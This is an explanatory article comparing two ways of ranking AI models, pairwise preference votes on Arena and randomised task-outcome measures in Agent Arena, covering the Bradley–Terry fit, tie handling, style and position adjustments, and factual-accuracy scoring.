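# Ranking AI systems by pairwise preference votes or by task outcomes

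## Two ways to rank AI systems

Companies, researchers and private users rank AI systems to choose among them, mainly in two ways. One is to show people two anonymous answers to the same request and ask which they prefer. The other is to give a system a task and record whether it succeeds. The company Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, built its reputation on the first method and has also published a ranking based on the second since June 2026. Because the first method measures preference and the second measures task completion, a model can lead one ranking without leading the other.

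Suppose a software team wants an assistant to write and repair code and to do research, such as finding the documentation for a library or comparing suppliers and drafting a summary. The team will adopt one of three models, A, B or C.

### Models, agents and harnesses

Each of the three is a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more of it. When the model is used as a chatbot, a person types a request (the prompt), the model returns an answer, and the person judges the answer mostly by reading it. The team wants an agent, which is a model that works through many steps with tools such as web search, files and a command line. Definitions of "agent" vary, but they tend to stress autonomy, goal-directedness and the ability to accomplish long and complex tasks, according to the 2025 AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted survey of thirty agents.

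A model needs surrounding software, called a harness, to open a file or run a test. The harness supplies the model's tools, instructions and memory, and the same model may perform differently or cost more in another harness. Arena tested 21 combinations of model and harness on coding in September 2026 and found that the harness could change the cost significantly even where success rates were similar. "Model A" in a ranking of agents therefore means model A in a particular harness. An agent may also contain several models, in which case the main one, called the orchestrator, selects which tools to call.

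A session is one person's continuous use of the assistant, and it can contain several tasks. For example, an engineer might ask the assistant to fix a failing payment test and then to write up the fix for a colleague, which makes two tasks in one session. The trace is the full record of the session's messages, tool calls, errors and files. An outcome is what happened to a task, such as the test passing, or the engineer asking for a correction and then rejecting the result. A signal is an outcome measure computed from traces, such as the share of tasks that users mark as done.

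### What each kind of evidence estimates

In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, including the population, the comparison and the outcome. Two careful studies can rank the same models differently because their estimands differ, so it helps to write the estimands down before looking at any scores.

The team might start with pairwise votes, in which its engineers type requests, see two answers side by side without the models' names, and pick one. The votes estimate the chance that a voter prefers A's answer to B's, for the people who vote and the prompts they type. A 64% chance would mean that A's answer wins about two comparisons in three, but not that either answer is correct, since a voter can reasonably prefer the better of two bad answers. Arena combines the chances for each pair of systems into one ranking by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which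 gives each system a score and derives every win probability from the difference between two scores.

The team could instead let its staff work as usual while software randomly assigns each new session to A, B or C. The estimand is then a treatment effect, the average change in an outcome caused by using one model instead of a stated baseline. If Y(A) is the outcome a session would have with model A, and Y(0) is the outcome it would have under the baseline, the treatment effect is the average of Y(A) − Y(0) over all sessions in the population. If the outcome is "the user marked the task as done", an effect of +0.05 means that users mark the task as done in five more sessions out of every hundred.

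The baseline is part of the definition, and changes to it can affect the scores. For the team, the natural baseline would be the assistant it uses today. Arena (2026) described a different baseline in the post that launched its agent ranking. It typically gives every available model an equal chance of being selected, so each model is compared with the average of the field. A model's score could then fall when a strong rival arrived, even if its own behaviour had not changed. To prevent this, Arena has anchored the scores to a set of established models since 18 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, which reproduce the company's own notices.

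The third possibility is a fixed task set. The team collects a hundred old bugs and research questions with known answers, runs every model on all of them, and has a grader (a test program, a person or another model) decide which attempts succeeded. The estimand is the share of these tasks that A completes, in that harness and by that grader's standard. A score of 71 out of 100 is easy to read, but how well it predicts performance on next month's bugs depends on how closely the hundred tasks resemble them and on whether the tasks and the grader are sound.

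There are two ways to rank but three kinds of evidence, because live sessions and fixed tasks both measure outcomes. Votes and outcomes can order the same models differently even if nobody makes a mistake, because a vote records only which answer was better, while an average outcome also reflects how much better it was. For example, model A's answers might save an engineer five minutes more than model B's on 60 of every 100 requests, while B's save an hour more than A's on the other 40. Engineers who always voted for the answer that saved them more time would prefer A in 60% of comparisons, even though B saves 21 minutes more per request on average.

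### Why random assignment matters

In a pairwise vote, both models answer the same prompt, and in a fixed task set, all the models attempt the same tasks. In a live session, usually only one model attempts the task. The engineer fixes the payment test once, with one model, and nobody learns how another would have done. Models therefore have to be compared across different sessions, and the validity of that comparison depends on how each session came to use its model.

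Suppose first that the engineers choose which model to use. They have heard that A is stronger, so they give it their hard tasks and give B the easy ones. The invented figures below cover a thousand tasks, half easy and half hard, and A is better at both kinds.

| How tasks reach the models | Model | Easy tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | All tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers choose | A | 96 of 100 | 240 of 400 | 336 of 500 (67%) |
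| Engineers choose | B | 360 of 400 | 40 of 100 | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Random assignment | A | 240 of 250 | 150 of 250 | 390 of 500 (78%) |
| Random assignment | B | 225 of 250 | 100 of 250 | 325 of 500 (65%) |

B appears to be 13 points ahead when the engineers choose which model to use. Random assignment gives the true difference for this mix of work, which is a 13-point lead for A. The models have the same abilities in both halves of the table, but A's good reputation worsens its record in the first half by influencing the engineers' choices.

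An analyst who knew which tasks were hard could correct the first comparison by looking at easy and hard tasks separately. But difficulty is awkward to record, and it is only one of the things that affect which model people choose. Patient users may favour one model and beginners another. Random assignment doesn't depend on any of these factors, so given enough sessions, the group that gets A and the group that gets B will be alike in difficulty, patience, skill and any unrecorded factors. The average outcome in A's group then estimates what the average would have been if every session had gone to A. The difference between the groups is therefore caused by the model, apart from chance variation, which shrinks as sessions accumulate.

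Random assignment determines which model each user gets, but it does not stop users from favoring a famous name, so Arena hides the models' names. In chat battles, it shows the names only after the vote and does not count votes cast while they are visible, according to its *FAQ*. In Agent Mode, where people use agents, the orchestrator's name stays hidden even after the user gives feedback, according to Arena's guide to the feature (2026).

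According to the same guide, each session normally keeps the model it began with, but the system may switch to another if a response is likely to fail and leave the session broken. Discarding these sessions, or crediting them only to the replacement model, would make a model that often fails look better than it is. Randomised trials usually handle this problem by counting each case under the treatment first assigned to it. Here, that would measure the effect of being assigned model A, with occasional replacement, rather than the effect of A working alone.

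Even with randomisation, an experiment on Arena's visitors estimates effects only for those visitors, with their tasks and in Arena's harness. The team's engineers may or may not resemble them.

### From Chatbot Arena to Agent Arena

In *Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) presented the original site on 3 May 2023, about a week after it opened. They had collected 4,700 valid votes on nine models. The first leader was Vicuna-13B, a model from LMSYS, the research group that ran the site. They favored voting because people give assistants open-ended problems, and it is very difficult to write a program to grade the answers. Test suites of the time mostly drew their questions from academic datasets. Zheng and colleagues also wanted a method that could handle many models without data on every pair, place a new model after relatively few trials, and produce a single order. Ratings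 of the kind used in chess seemed to meet all three requirements.

In a fuller paper also titled *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) addressed the concern that anonymous volunteers might be poor judges. They reported that the volunteers' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. This supports voting on the sort of chat answers people were collecting then. It is weaker support for voting on a long piece of agent work, where a judge may have to run the code or open the sources before forming a view.

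In September 2024, the research group LMSYS moved Chatbot Arena to its own site, lmarena.ai (*Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). In April 2025, the people behind it announced a company, LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. By June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

Arena launched Agent Arena, a ranking of orchestrators that uses no pairwise votes, on 4 June 2026. Arena explained that people had begun to use agents for a much wider range of work, so that "both task coverage and task complexity are growing in tandem", and that it wanted an evaluation that could grow with them. In one week around the launch, Agent Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions. Writing code made up 17.5% of the tasks, and research and lookup made up 10.8%. Sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls.

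This is a persuasive argument against fixed task sets, because a list written in January will miss much of what people ask for in June. It is less convincing as an argument against votes, which also grow with use. The bigger difficulty with votes is the length of the work. Some threads in Agent Mode run to hundreds of turns, and someone comparing two agents over that many turns would have to supervise and correct both, then inspect two sets of files. People can still compare agents on some tasks. *Computer Agent Arena*, an open-source research platform, ranks agents that operate a computer by having people compare them head to head. Since October 2026, users of Arena's own Agent Mode have sometimes chosen between two images, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that these choices count towards its image ranking.

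Agent Arena assigns each session's orchestrator at random and computes signals from the traces. It had five signals at launch and now has four. Its headline figure, net improvement, is a model's treatment effect averaged over these signals. The result is an outcome ranking, but several of those outcomes are people's reactions to the work. One signal depends on users pressing a button to confirm that a task is done, and another on whether they praise the work or complain about it. If an engineer approves a payment fix that later fails in production, the approval still counts as a favourable outcome.

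### Arena as a business

Arena's paying customers include firms whose models it ranks. In September 2025 LMArena began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives model developers and other companies detailed analyses drawn from its users' feedback. Zhang (2025) named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta as primary customers in *LMArena*, a company profile for the investment research service Contrary Research. Developers also place unreleased models on the site under codenames to see how the public receives them.

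Arena's annualised revenue rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million the following June, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), though customers pay for what they use, so the income does not recur as a subscription would. Yupp, the only other start-up that ranked models by crowd choice, closed in March 2026. In October 2026 Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

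Arena has promised since its founding as a company that payment will not affect rank. It committed to evaluating all publicly released models by the same method regardless of commercial interest, keeping the leaderboard free, and continuing to publish key datasets. It has a business reason to keep its word, since its customers compete with one another and a ranking that visibly favoured one would be worth little to the rest. But paying customers can still gain an advantage when all models are scored the same way. A laboratory that buys the analyses learns in detail where its model loses and can train the next one accordingly; LMArena advertised the service as a means of improving models. If the maker of A is a customer and the maker of C is not, A may climb because it has become more useful, or because its maker has learned what Arena's users reward. The team choosing an assistant would want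 to know which, but cannot tell from the leaderboard position.

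## Collecting votes and computing a ranking from them

Anyone who ranks models by votes has to decide which models to pair, which votes to discard, how to count a tie, and what besides the models might have swayed the voter. Each decision can change the scores. Arena has documented most of its decisions, so others can copy its procedure for ranking chat models and check the resulting ranking.

### From a prompt to a counted vote

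Visitors to Arena write their own prompts. The site draws two models, sends the prompt to both, and shows the answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". Arena calls this a battle. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models before voting. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of changes in how people judge language models, there are four voting buttons: Model A wins, Model B wins, a tie, or neither answer is good. Arena reveals the models' names after the vote and then draws a new pair, even if the visitor stays in the same chat.

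The site has voters compare two answers instead of scoring each out of ten because people don't share a grading standard. One person's seven may be another's nine, but both can usually pick the better answer.

Each vote compares two models drawn at random, but some pairs are more likely to be drawn than others. Drawing all pairs equally often would waste votes on contests with an obvious winner. The 2024 paper *Chatbot Arena* describes a rule that draws a pair more often the more another vote would reduce the uncertainty about its win rate. In a simulation built from 213,576 past votes, estimating the win rates to a set precision took 4,400 votes with this rule and 6,800 with an even draw. The saving was much smaller for the models' scores (16,400 votes against 17,200).

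Other aims have also affected which models are drawn for battles. Under an earlier policy, LMArena gave a new model a sampling weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes, and gave the top ten models a weight of 3 so that visitors would enjoy the site. The April 2026 policy requires at least one publicly available model in every battle. Arena reserves at least 20% of battles for two public models, and the rest can include one unreleased model.

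Arena then discards some of the votes. Voting is no longer anonymous if a model mentions its own name or its maker's, so the site removes conversations that contain words such as "Claude" or "OpenAI". It also removes image requests that visitors mistakenly sent to the text ranking, and the rare battles in which a model was paired with itself because the site was briefly serving it from two addresses. In January 2026 Arena began removing duplicate votes from its text-to-image and video rankings and applied its other filters more consistently. The rankings changed little, though scores based on few votes could move more.

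Since September 2025 Arena has also removed the votes of users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous. The 2024 paper shows how such a test can work. The test converts each vote into a p-value and adds up −2 ln p over the user's votes. For example, a vote for a model that only 5% of earlier voters preferred in the same match-up has a p-value of about 0.05. One such vote may be a matter of taste, but ten in a row are unlikely to be only that. At the stricter of the paper's two settings, one such vote scores 6.0, below the threshold of 7.8, while ten score 60, above the threshold of 35 for ten votes. The test checks each user at five random moments, so that users can't time their behaviour to escape it.

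The researchers tried the test on 25 users they had manually identified as anomalous, for instance for typing "hi" a hundred times, and on 25 ordinary users. At the stricter setting, it flagged 13 of the anomalous users, about half, and one ordinary user.

### The Bradley–Terry fit

The remaining votes form a table of wins and losses for each pair of models. Arena turns the table into a single list with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. If a and b are the scores of models A and B, then

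P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The analyst therefore has to fix one score, or the average score, by convention.

The fit chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. If w(i, j) is the number of times model i beat model j, the likelihood of the whole record is

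L = the product, over all pairs, of P(i beats j)^w(i, j) × P(j beats i)^w(j, i),

and a computer searches for the scores that make L as large as possible. Statisticians will recognise this as a logistic regression, in which each vote is one observation.

For example, suppose that A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, that B beats C in 60 of 100, and that nobody has compared A with C. For A and B, the logarithm of the likelihood is 60 ln p + 40 ln(1 − p), where p is the probability that A wins. It peaks at p = 0.6, where it equals −67.3, compared with −69.3 at p = 0.5 and −69.6 at p = 0.7. The score difference that gives A a 60% chance of winning is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405.

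Arena puts the scores on a chess-like scale, where 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1, by multiplying them by 400/ln 10, which is about 173.7, and adding 1,000. A's lead over B becomes 0.405 × 173.7, or about 70 points, and B leads C by the same amount. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call the conversion purely cosmetic, since it leaves the predictions unchanged. (They give the multiplier as 400, which would suit scores in base-10 logarithms.)

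A now leads C by about 141 points, although nobody has compared them. The odds multiply along the chain, so A is favored over C by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, and the predicted chance that A beats C is 2.25/3.25, or 69%. A site can therefore rank hundreds of models without votes on every pair, as long as some chain of comparisons connects any two models. If no model in one group has been compared with any model in another, the votes can't be used to estimate the gap between the groups.

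Suppose next that 100 people do compare A with C, and that A wins only 55 times. No set of scores can reproduce all three win rates (60%, 60% and 55%). The best-fitting scores put neighbours about 35 points apart, which predicts that A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 55% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time. These predictions match A's total of 115 wins in 200 votes, but are off by about five percentage points for each pairing.

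When the fit has to compromise in this way, the number of votes on each pair affects the result. If the site drew A against B ten times as often as the other pairs, the scores would follow the A–B votes more closely. The 2024 paper corrects for this by dividing the weight of each vote by the probability of drawing its pair, so that the scores estimate what an even draw would have produced. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package that computes the site's rankings, also includes a reweighting for models with few battles.

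### Counting ties

The Bradley–Terry formula does not account for ties, but *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that they make up roughly 30–40% of the votes in the three public Arena datasets it examined. The site counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, according to a December 2023 *Chatbot Arena* post.

The treatment of ties can change the scores substantially. If A wins 45 of 100 votes against B, loses 25 and ties 30, the half-and-half rule counts each tie as half a win for each system, which gives A 60 wins to 40 and a lead of 70 points. Dropping the ties leaves 45 wins to 25 and a lead of 102 points. Under the half-and-half rule, a predicted 60% includes half of the ties, so it doesn't mean that A wins 60 battles in 100. Because the scores are relative, a tie between two good answers affects them in the same way as a tie between two bad ones.

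Statisticians have better models of ties. The Rao–Kupper model adds a threshold below which a voter cannot tell the answers apart. With π = e^score for each AI model, the chance that A wins becomes π(A) / (π(A) + νπ(B)), where ν is at least 1 and a larger ν means more ties. The Davidson model instead makes the chance of a tie proportional to √(π(A)π(B)). Both use one number for the tendency to tie across all pairs. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, found that one number was too few for Arena's data and produced errors of more than 10% on the ties. Letting the tendency vary from one AI model to another reduced these errors about a hundredfold.

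Both of these statistical models imply that ties grow rarer as the gap between two AI models widens, and the half-and-half rule treats a tie as evidence that the two are equal. But across 106,000 battles among 55 text models, Tang and colleagues found that how close two models were in rating had almost no bearing on how often they drew. The prompt mattered more. In a sample of 3,000 battles, draws were 37% more likely on the prompts that GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective. A tie on a question both models can answer, such as the capital of France, is very weak evidence of their relative strength.

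Tang and colleagues also found that ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of the next battle by a relative 1.1% for Bradley–Terry and 3.0% for Elo, the chess rating system, even though the test battles still included draws. They used a version of Bradley–Terry that updates after every battle, so the gain may differ for a fit that uses all the votes at once. An organiser with many easy prompts would still do well to compute the scores both with and without draws.

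### Why the site gave up Elo ratings

From its launch until December 2023, the site used Elo. The formula for the win probability is the same as in Bradley–Terry, but Elo updates the ratings after each game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K determines how far one game can move a rating. The order of the games also affects the final ratings. Suppose A and B both start on 1,000 points, K is 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, it rises to 1,016 and then falls to 998.5. If B wins first, A finishes on 1,001.5.

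Chess federations have good reason to give recent games more weight, since players improve and decline. A language model with fixed parameters does neither, and the site holds the full record of its votes, so there is no benefit in discounting older ones. The site's operators first reduced the effect of vote order by shuffling the votes into 1,000 random orders and combining the resulting ratings. This made the ratings stable, but the confidence intervals were too wide. When the site switched to Bradley–Terry, *Chatbot Arena* reported that the new method produced almost the same ranking with better intervals.

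Bradley–Terry requires each model to stay the same, but a company can alter a model without changing its name, so the site began listing dated versions separately. When it split the votes for GPT-4, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June 2023 version scored 1152. The operators had retired the March version before many newer models arrived, which might have inflated its score, so they brought it back. Its win rates held up over another 1,000 votes.

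### Uneven numbers of comparisons

A site that keeps adding models always has more votes on some than on others. In *Ranking Unraveled* (2024), Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared how well four rating systems handle this imbalance. Their Arena data contained 244,978 votes on 57 models, with between 954 and 30,416 votes per model. For contrast, they used SLAM, a controlled study of 11 models with 501 to 529 comparisons each. They fitted each system to three quarters of the votes and used it to predict the rest.

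Besides Elo and Bradley–Terry, they tested a Markov chain and Glicko. The Markov chain moves imaginary walkers from model to model, favouring the winner at each step. Glicko, a chess rating system, records how uncertain each rating is as a "rating deviation" and shrinks a rating difference when the opponent's rating is uncertain. A 100-point lead counts as 84 points over an opponent with a rating deviation of 200, but almost in full over one with a deviation of 30.

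In the table, the F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the predicted win counts match the actual ones. The last two columns show how often the final ranking kept three models in order when the first had beaten the second and the second had beaten the third.

| Rating system | F1, Arena (uneven) | F1, SLAM (even) | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.90 | 0.87 | 68.2% | 52.5% |
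| Glicko | 0.88 | 0.88 | 56.5% | 53.3% |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.82 | 0.87 | 77.3% | 56.7% |
| Markov chain | 0.77 | 0.88 | 51.4% | 51.7% |

The four systems predict equally well on even data but differ in how well they predict on uneven data. Daynauth and colleagues rejected Elo despite its high F1 score, because its ratings depended heavily on K and some stayed unstable even after 1,000 reshuffles. They recommended Glicko for large, uneven collections of votes and Bradley–Terry for small or even ones.

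Uneven numbers of comparisons don't seem to fully explain Bradley–Terry's puzzlingly weak prediction score. Elo and Bradley–Terry use the same formula for the win probability, and Bradley–Terry picks the scores that make the observed votes most likely. With almost 245,000 votes on 57 models, no other set of scores should do much better on average. The difference may come from how the F1 score averages over rarely compared pairs, or from how each program handled ties. Tang and colleagues counted correct predictions instead and got a different order. Bradley–Terry, Glicko-2 (a later version of Glicko) and TrueSkill (a system made for Xbox Live) were almost level, and Elo trailed them by a median of 3.6 percentage points.

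A new model can still win most of its first few hundred battles by luck and get too high a score. "You need many, many games to know what the truth is," Michigan researcher Jason Mars says in Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*. Glicko accounts for this uncertainty when it computes ratings. A Bradley–Terry ranking shows it only in the confidence intervals, so readers who don't check them can be misled.

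### Adding style to the fit

Analysts of team sports often add a term for home advantage to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that a team doesn't get credit for playing at home. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the same idea to the length and formatting of answers. Writing σ(x) for 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

The four z terms are the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold passages and lists. The γ terms are the weights of those differences, and the fit estimates them together with the scores. Each difference is relative. For length, it is

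(length of A's answer − length of B's answer) / (length of A's answer + length of B's answer),

which the analyst then normalises to make the weights comparable. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) differ by only 0.02 before normalising, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33.

LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. On the chess-like scale, 0.249 is about 43 points per unit of the normalised difference. So if A beats B in 60 of 100 votes and A's answers are always one unit longer, style control subtracts 43 points for length from A's 70-point lead, leaving 27.

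Adjusting a ranking for answer length works only if length varies separately from the model. If model A's answers are always longer than its opponents' by the same amount, we can't tell from A's battles whether voters prefer A or prefer long answers. The estimate of length's effect must then come from other models' battles, and applying it to A assumes that length influences voters equally whichever model wrote the answer.

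The correction can also go too far, because a worked explanation may make an answer both longer and more useful, and the fit will attribute some of that usefulness to length. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and said it hoped to run randomised trials. The correction moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

The choice of covariates is a judgement call and has changed over time. Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. In August 2025, Arena set its search ranking to the plain Bradley–Terry fit after noticing that style affected search answers differently from ordinary chat.

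### Votes from direct chats

Most chatbot users talk to one model at a time, and until 2026 such conversations on Arena produced no votes for the ranking. In March 2026 the site began experimentally turning 10% of these direct-chat sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models. On 12 May 2026 Arena started counting the votes from these battles, which it calls Battles in Direct, and said it would gradually add those collected since March.

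The extra votes narrow the confidence intervals and stabilize the ranks sooner, and they also change the mix of prompts. Battles that begin mid-conversation include earlier context, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder, with more coding and more detailed instructions. These prompts are probably closer to the work of a team choosing a programming assistant.

But the new votes contained two biases. Voters favoured the model on the left, and they favoured models from the same organisation as the one that had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term for each to the fit for its text, vision, search and document rankings. In the notation used for style control, a natural way to write the result is

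P(left beats right) = σ(left score − right score + style terms + δd + κs).

The variable d is 1 for a battle in a direct chat and 0 otherwise. The variable s is 1 if only the left-hand model comes from the organisation whose model answered the earlier turns, −1 if only the right-hand model does, and 0 otherwise. If two equally good models met in direct chats and the left-hand one won 54 times in 100, the fit would assign about 28 points to the position and none to the model.

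The advantage a model gets from having the same maker as the model a visitor was chatting with is a more serious problem than the effect of position. If every model appears on the left half the time, position favours none of them in the long run, although it blurs the differences between them. The shared-maker effect doesn't cancel, because visitors choose which model they chat with, so the makers of popular models would benefit more. It may not be wholly a bias, since some visitors chose that maker because they genuinely like how its models answer. Removing the effect makes sense in a ranking for the general public, but less sense in one for a company whose staff already work with one maker's models.

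Neither term accounts for another difference between the two kinds of votes. Arena discards a direct battle if the visitor skips the vote, so every direct vote is a win or a loss. In the earlier example, a record of 45 wins, 25 losses and 30 ties gives A a 70-point lead in ordinary battles. If the 30 undecided voters had seen the same answers in direct chats and skipped the vote, A would have led by 102 points. The gaps between models may therefore widen as direct votes become a larger share of the total, even if the models stay the same.

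### Checking a published vote ranking

The first thing to check is the number of votes behind each score. According to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena collects at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, for an unreleased model. If the model then goes public, the site marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, so a high debut score with that label may still change.

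The confidence intervals show which differences in rank have support. Under the rule in the 2024 paper, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. LMArena published a sample calculation on models from 2025 that shows how much this can matter. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,124, with an interval from 1,118 to 1,131, and ranks first alone. The next five models scored between 1,098 and 1,075, but by this rule all five share second place, because only Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval is clear of theirs. (Strictly, the rule calls for somewhat wider intervals that cover all the scores at once, which would produce more shared ranks.)

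It is harder to find out who voted. In January 2024 the site had votes from about 90,000 users, 77% of the conversations were in English, and the researchers expected hobbyists and AI researchers to be over-represented. Since November 2025 Arena has published separate rankings for eight occupational fields, including software, and for the 5.5% of prompts it classes as expert-level. These may match a reader's particular use better, but they are based on fewer votes.

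Discarded votes are even harder to check. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025 so that others could reproduce it, but the FAQ on Arena's current site offers "a portion" of the voting data. An outsider with the votes and the Arena-Rank package can repeat the fit, but this doesn't test the filters, because the package leaves out the data pipeline that feeds it. To test the filters, a reader would need the number of votes each one removed, preferably by model.

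Scores from April 2026 and June 2026 may come from different formulas and different kinds of battle, so readers need to know which covariates are in the fit and when they last changed. It also helps to compare the rankings with and without style control, if both are available. If A is ahead of B only when style control is off, A's lead depends on longer or more heavily formatted answers, and a team can ask its engineers whether they want those.

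## Testing what the votes reward

A site can count its votes correctly and still produce a ranking that favours qualities its readers don't need. Researchers have tested vote rankings by studying how votes relate to the way answers are presented, checking the answers' facts, and examining whether one score per model can account for both contests between similar models and differences in voters' tastes.

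### Presentation

LMSYS could not tell whether its style control removed a bias or part of the answers' quality. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) examines the same question using about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024 and where Zilinskas works. The votes cover French-language conversations with 116 models and exclude ties.

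About 11% of conversations continued after the vote, so the researchers rebuilt each answer as it stood when the visitor voted. They counted bold passages, headings, lists, code blocks and emoji, and measured length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary. To measure variety, they divided the number of different words in every 50-word stretch by 50 and averaged the results. The same ratio over a whole answer would be lower for longer answers, because common words recur.

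The researchers added these measures to the Bradley–Terry fit, as in style control. The table gives the change in the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation in each feature.

| Feature | Fitted alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
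| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

The last column uses the 127,092 votes with complete measurements. Its figure for lists and the middle column's figure for code blocks are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Most of the formatting estimates shrink from left to right. Long answers tend to contain more bold text and lists, so the fit splits the effect among features that occur together. The estimates for bold text and varied vocabulary were the most robust across versions of the analysis. Both features have only a small effect on a single vote. Between two evenly matched answers, 11% higher odds mean a 52.6% chance of winning, and 16.8% higher odds mean 53.9%. Readability added almost nothing.

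Small advantages can still change a model's rank a lot, because a model that formats heavily does so consistently. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's live ranking adjusts for length and formatting by default, and GPT-5.3 ranked first there on 27 July 2026. With the adjustment switched off, GPT-5.3 dropped to 47th and Mistral Medium 2508 rose from 28th to 2nd.

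If presentation only distorted the votes, removing its influence should bring the ranking closer to tests of ability that don't use votes. Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign of this. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. For the 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure built from many benchmarks, the correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation slightly on all seven benchmarks they tried, though each drop could be due to chance. The comparison is also weak because some benchmarks had only ten models in common with Compar:IA, and neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium 2508 had a match in the Epoch index, so the largest changes in rank went untested.

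The study therefore leaves open the question that LMSYS could not answer. Bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when the visitor voted after a single prompt, but by only 3.1% after a longer exchange. The figure for vocabulary hardly changed (16.2% and 13.7%). Perhaps people rely on visual cues until they have seen more of a model's work. But visitors choose whether to continue, and those who do may want different things from those who stop. An experiment that showed voters the same content with different formatting would settle the question. Until someone runs one, Zilinskas and colleagues advise arenas to publish the raw and adjusted rankings together and to describe the adjustment as a choice.

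Arena responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that preference is a proper thing to measure. "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do," it says, since formatting and prose help people understand an answer. This is right for chat, where a reader benefits from an explanation that is easier to follow, even though no benchmark score would measure that benefit. The argument is weaker when someone will act on the answer, because a pleasing layout can hide a serious mistake. Its strength then depends on how well voters notice mistakes.

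### Correctness

On 14 July 2026 Arena launched an optional version of its text and search rankings that counts factual accuracy as well as votes. Arena randomly samples battles and splits each answer into separate claims. It keeps claims that someone could check on the web, such as a president's age, and drops those that no one could, such as that the president is doing a good job. AI search agents estimate the probability that each remaining claim is true, and Arena calibrates these estimates against claims with verified labels. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a wider gap counts as a stronger win.

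Some answers contain nothing to check. Such an answer ties with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false, so it can't lose. A model could therefore top a purely factual ranking by never committing itself to anything. To prevent this, Arena fits one set of scores to both kinds of result, choosing the scores that minimise (apart from a small technical penalty)

(1 − w) × (misfit to the votes) + w × (misfit to the factual comparisons),

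where each misfit is the negative logarithm of a Bradley–Terry likelihood and w is 0.25 by default. Suppose A wins 60% of the votes against B but only 40% of the factual comparisons. If the fit covers just these two models and averages each misfit over its own battles, it treats A as winning 55% of the time, and A's lead shrinks from 70 points to 35.

Style control subtracts an influence on the votes, whereas the factual ranking adds a direct measurement of one part of the substance.

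Arena has checked more than two million claims, from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. In the text battles, 87% of the claims were true and answers averaged five claims each, or about two false claims in every three answers. In the search battles, 89% were true, but answers averaged nearly ten claims each, or about one false claim per answer. Arena compares answers by average truthfulness and not by the number of errors, so a long report with two false claims in twenty scores higher than a short one with one in five.

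Most of the models that voters like best lose points as w rises. OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models gain or hold steady, while Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models fall or hold steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fall sharply. Across all models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between the vote score and the factual score. The vote ranking is therefore a poor way to tell which model makes fewer false statements, at least as judged by Arena's checkers.

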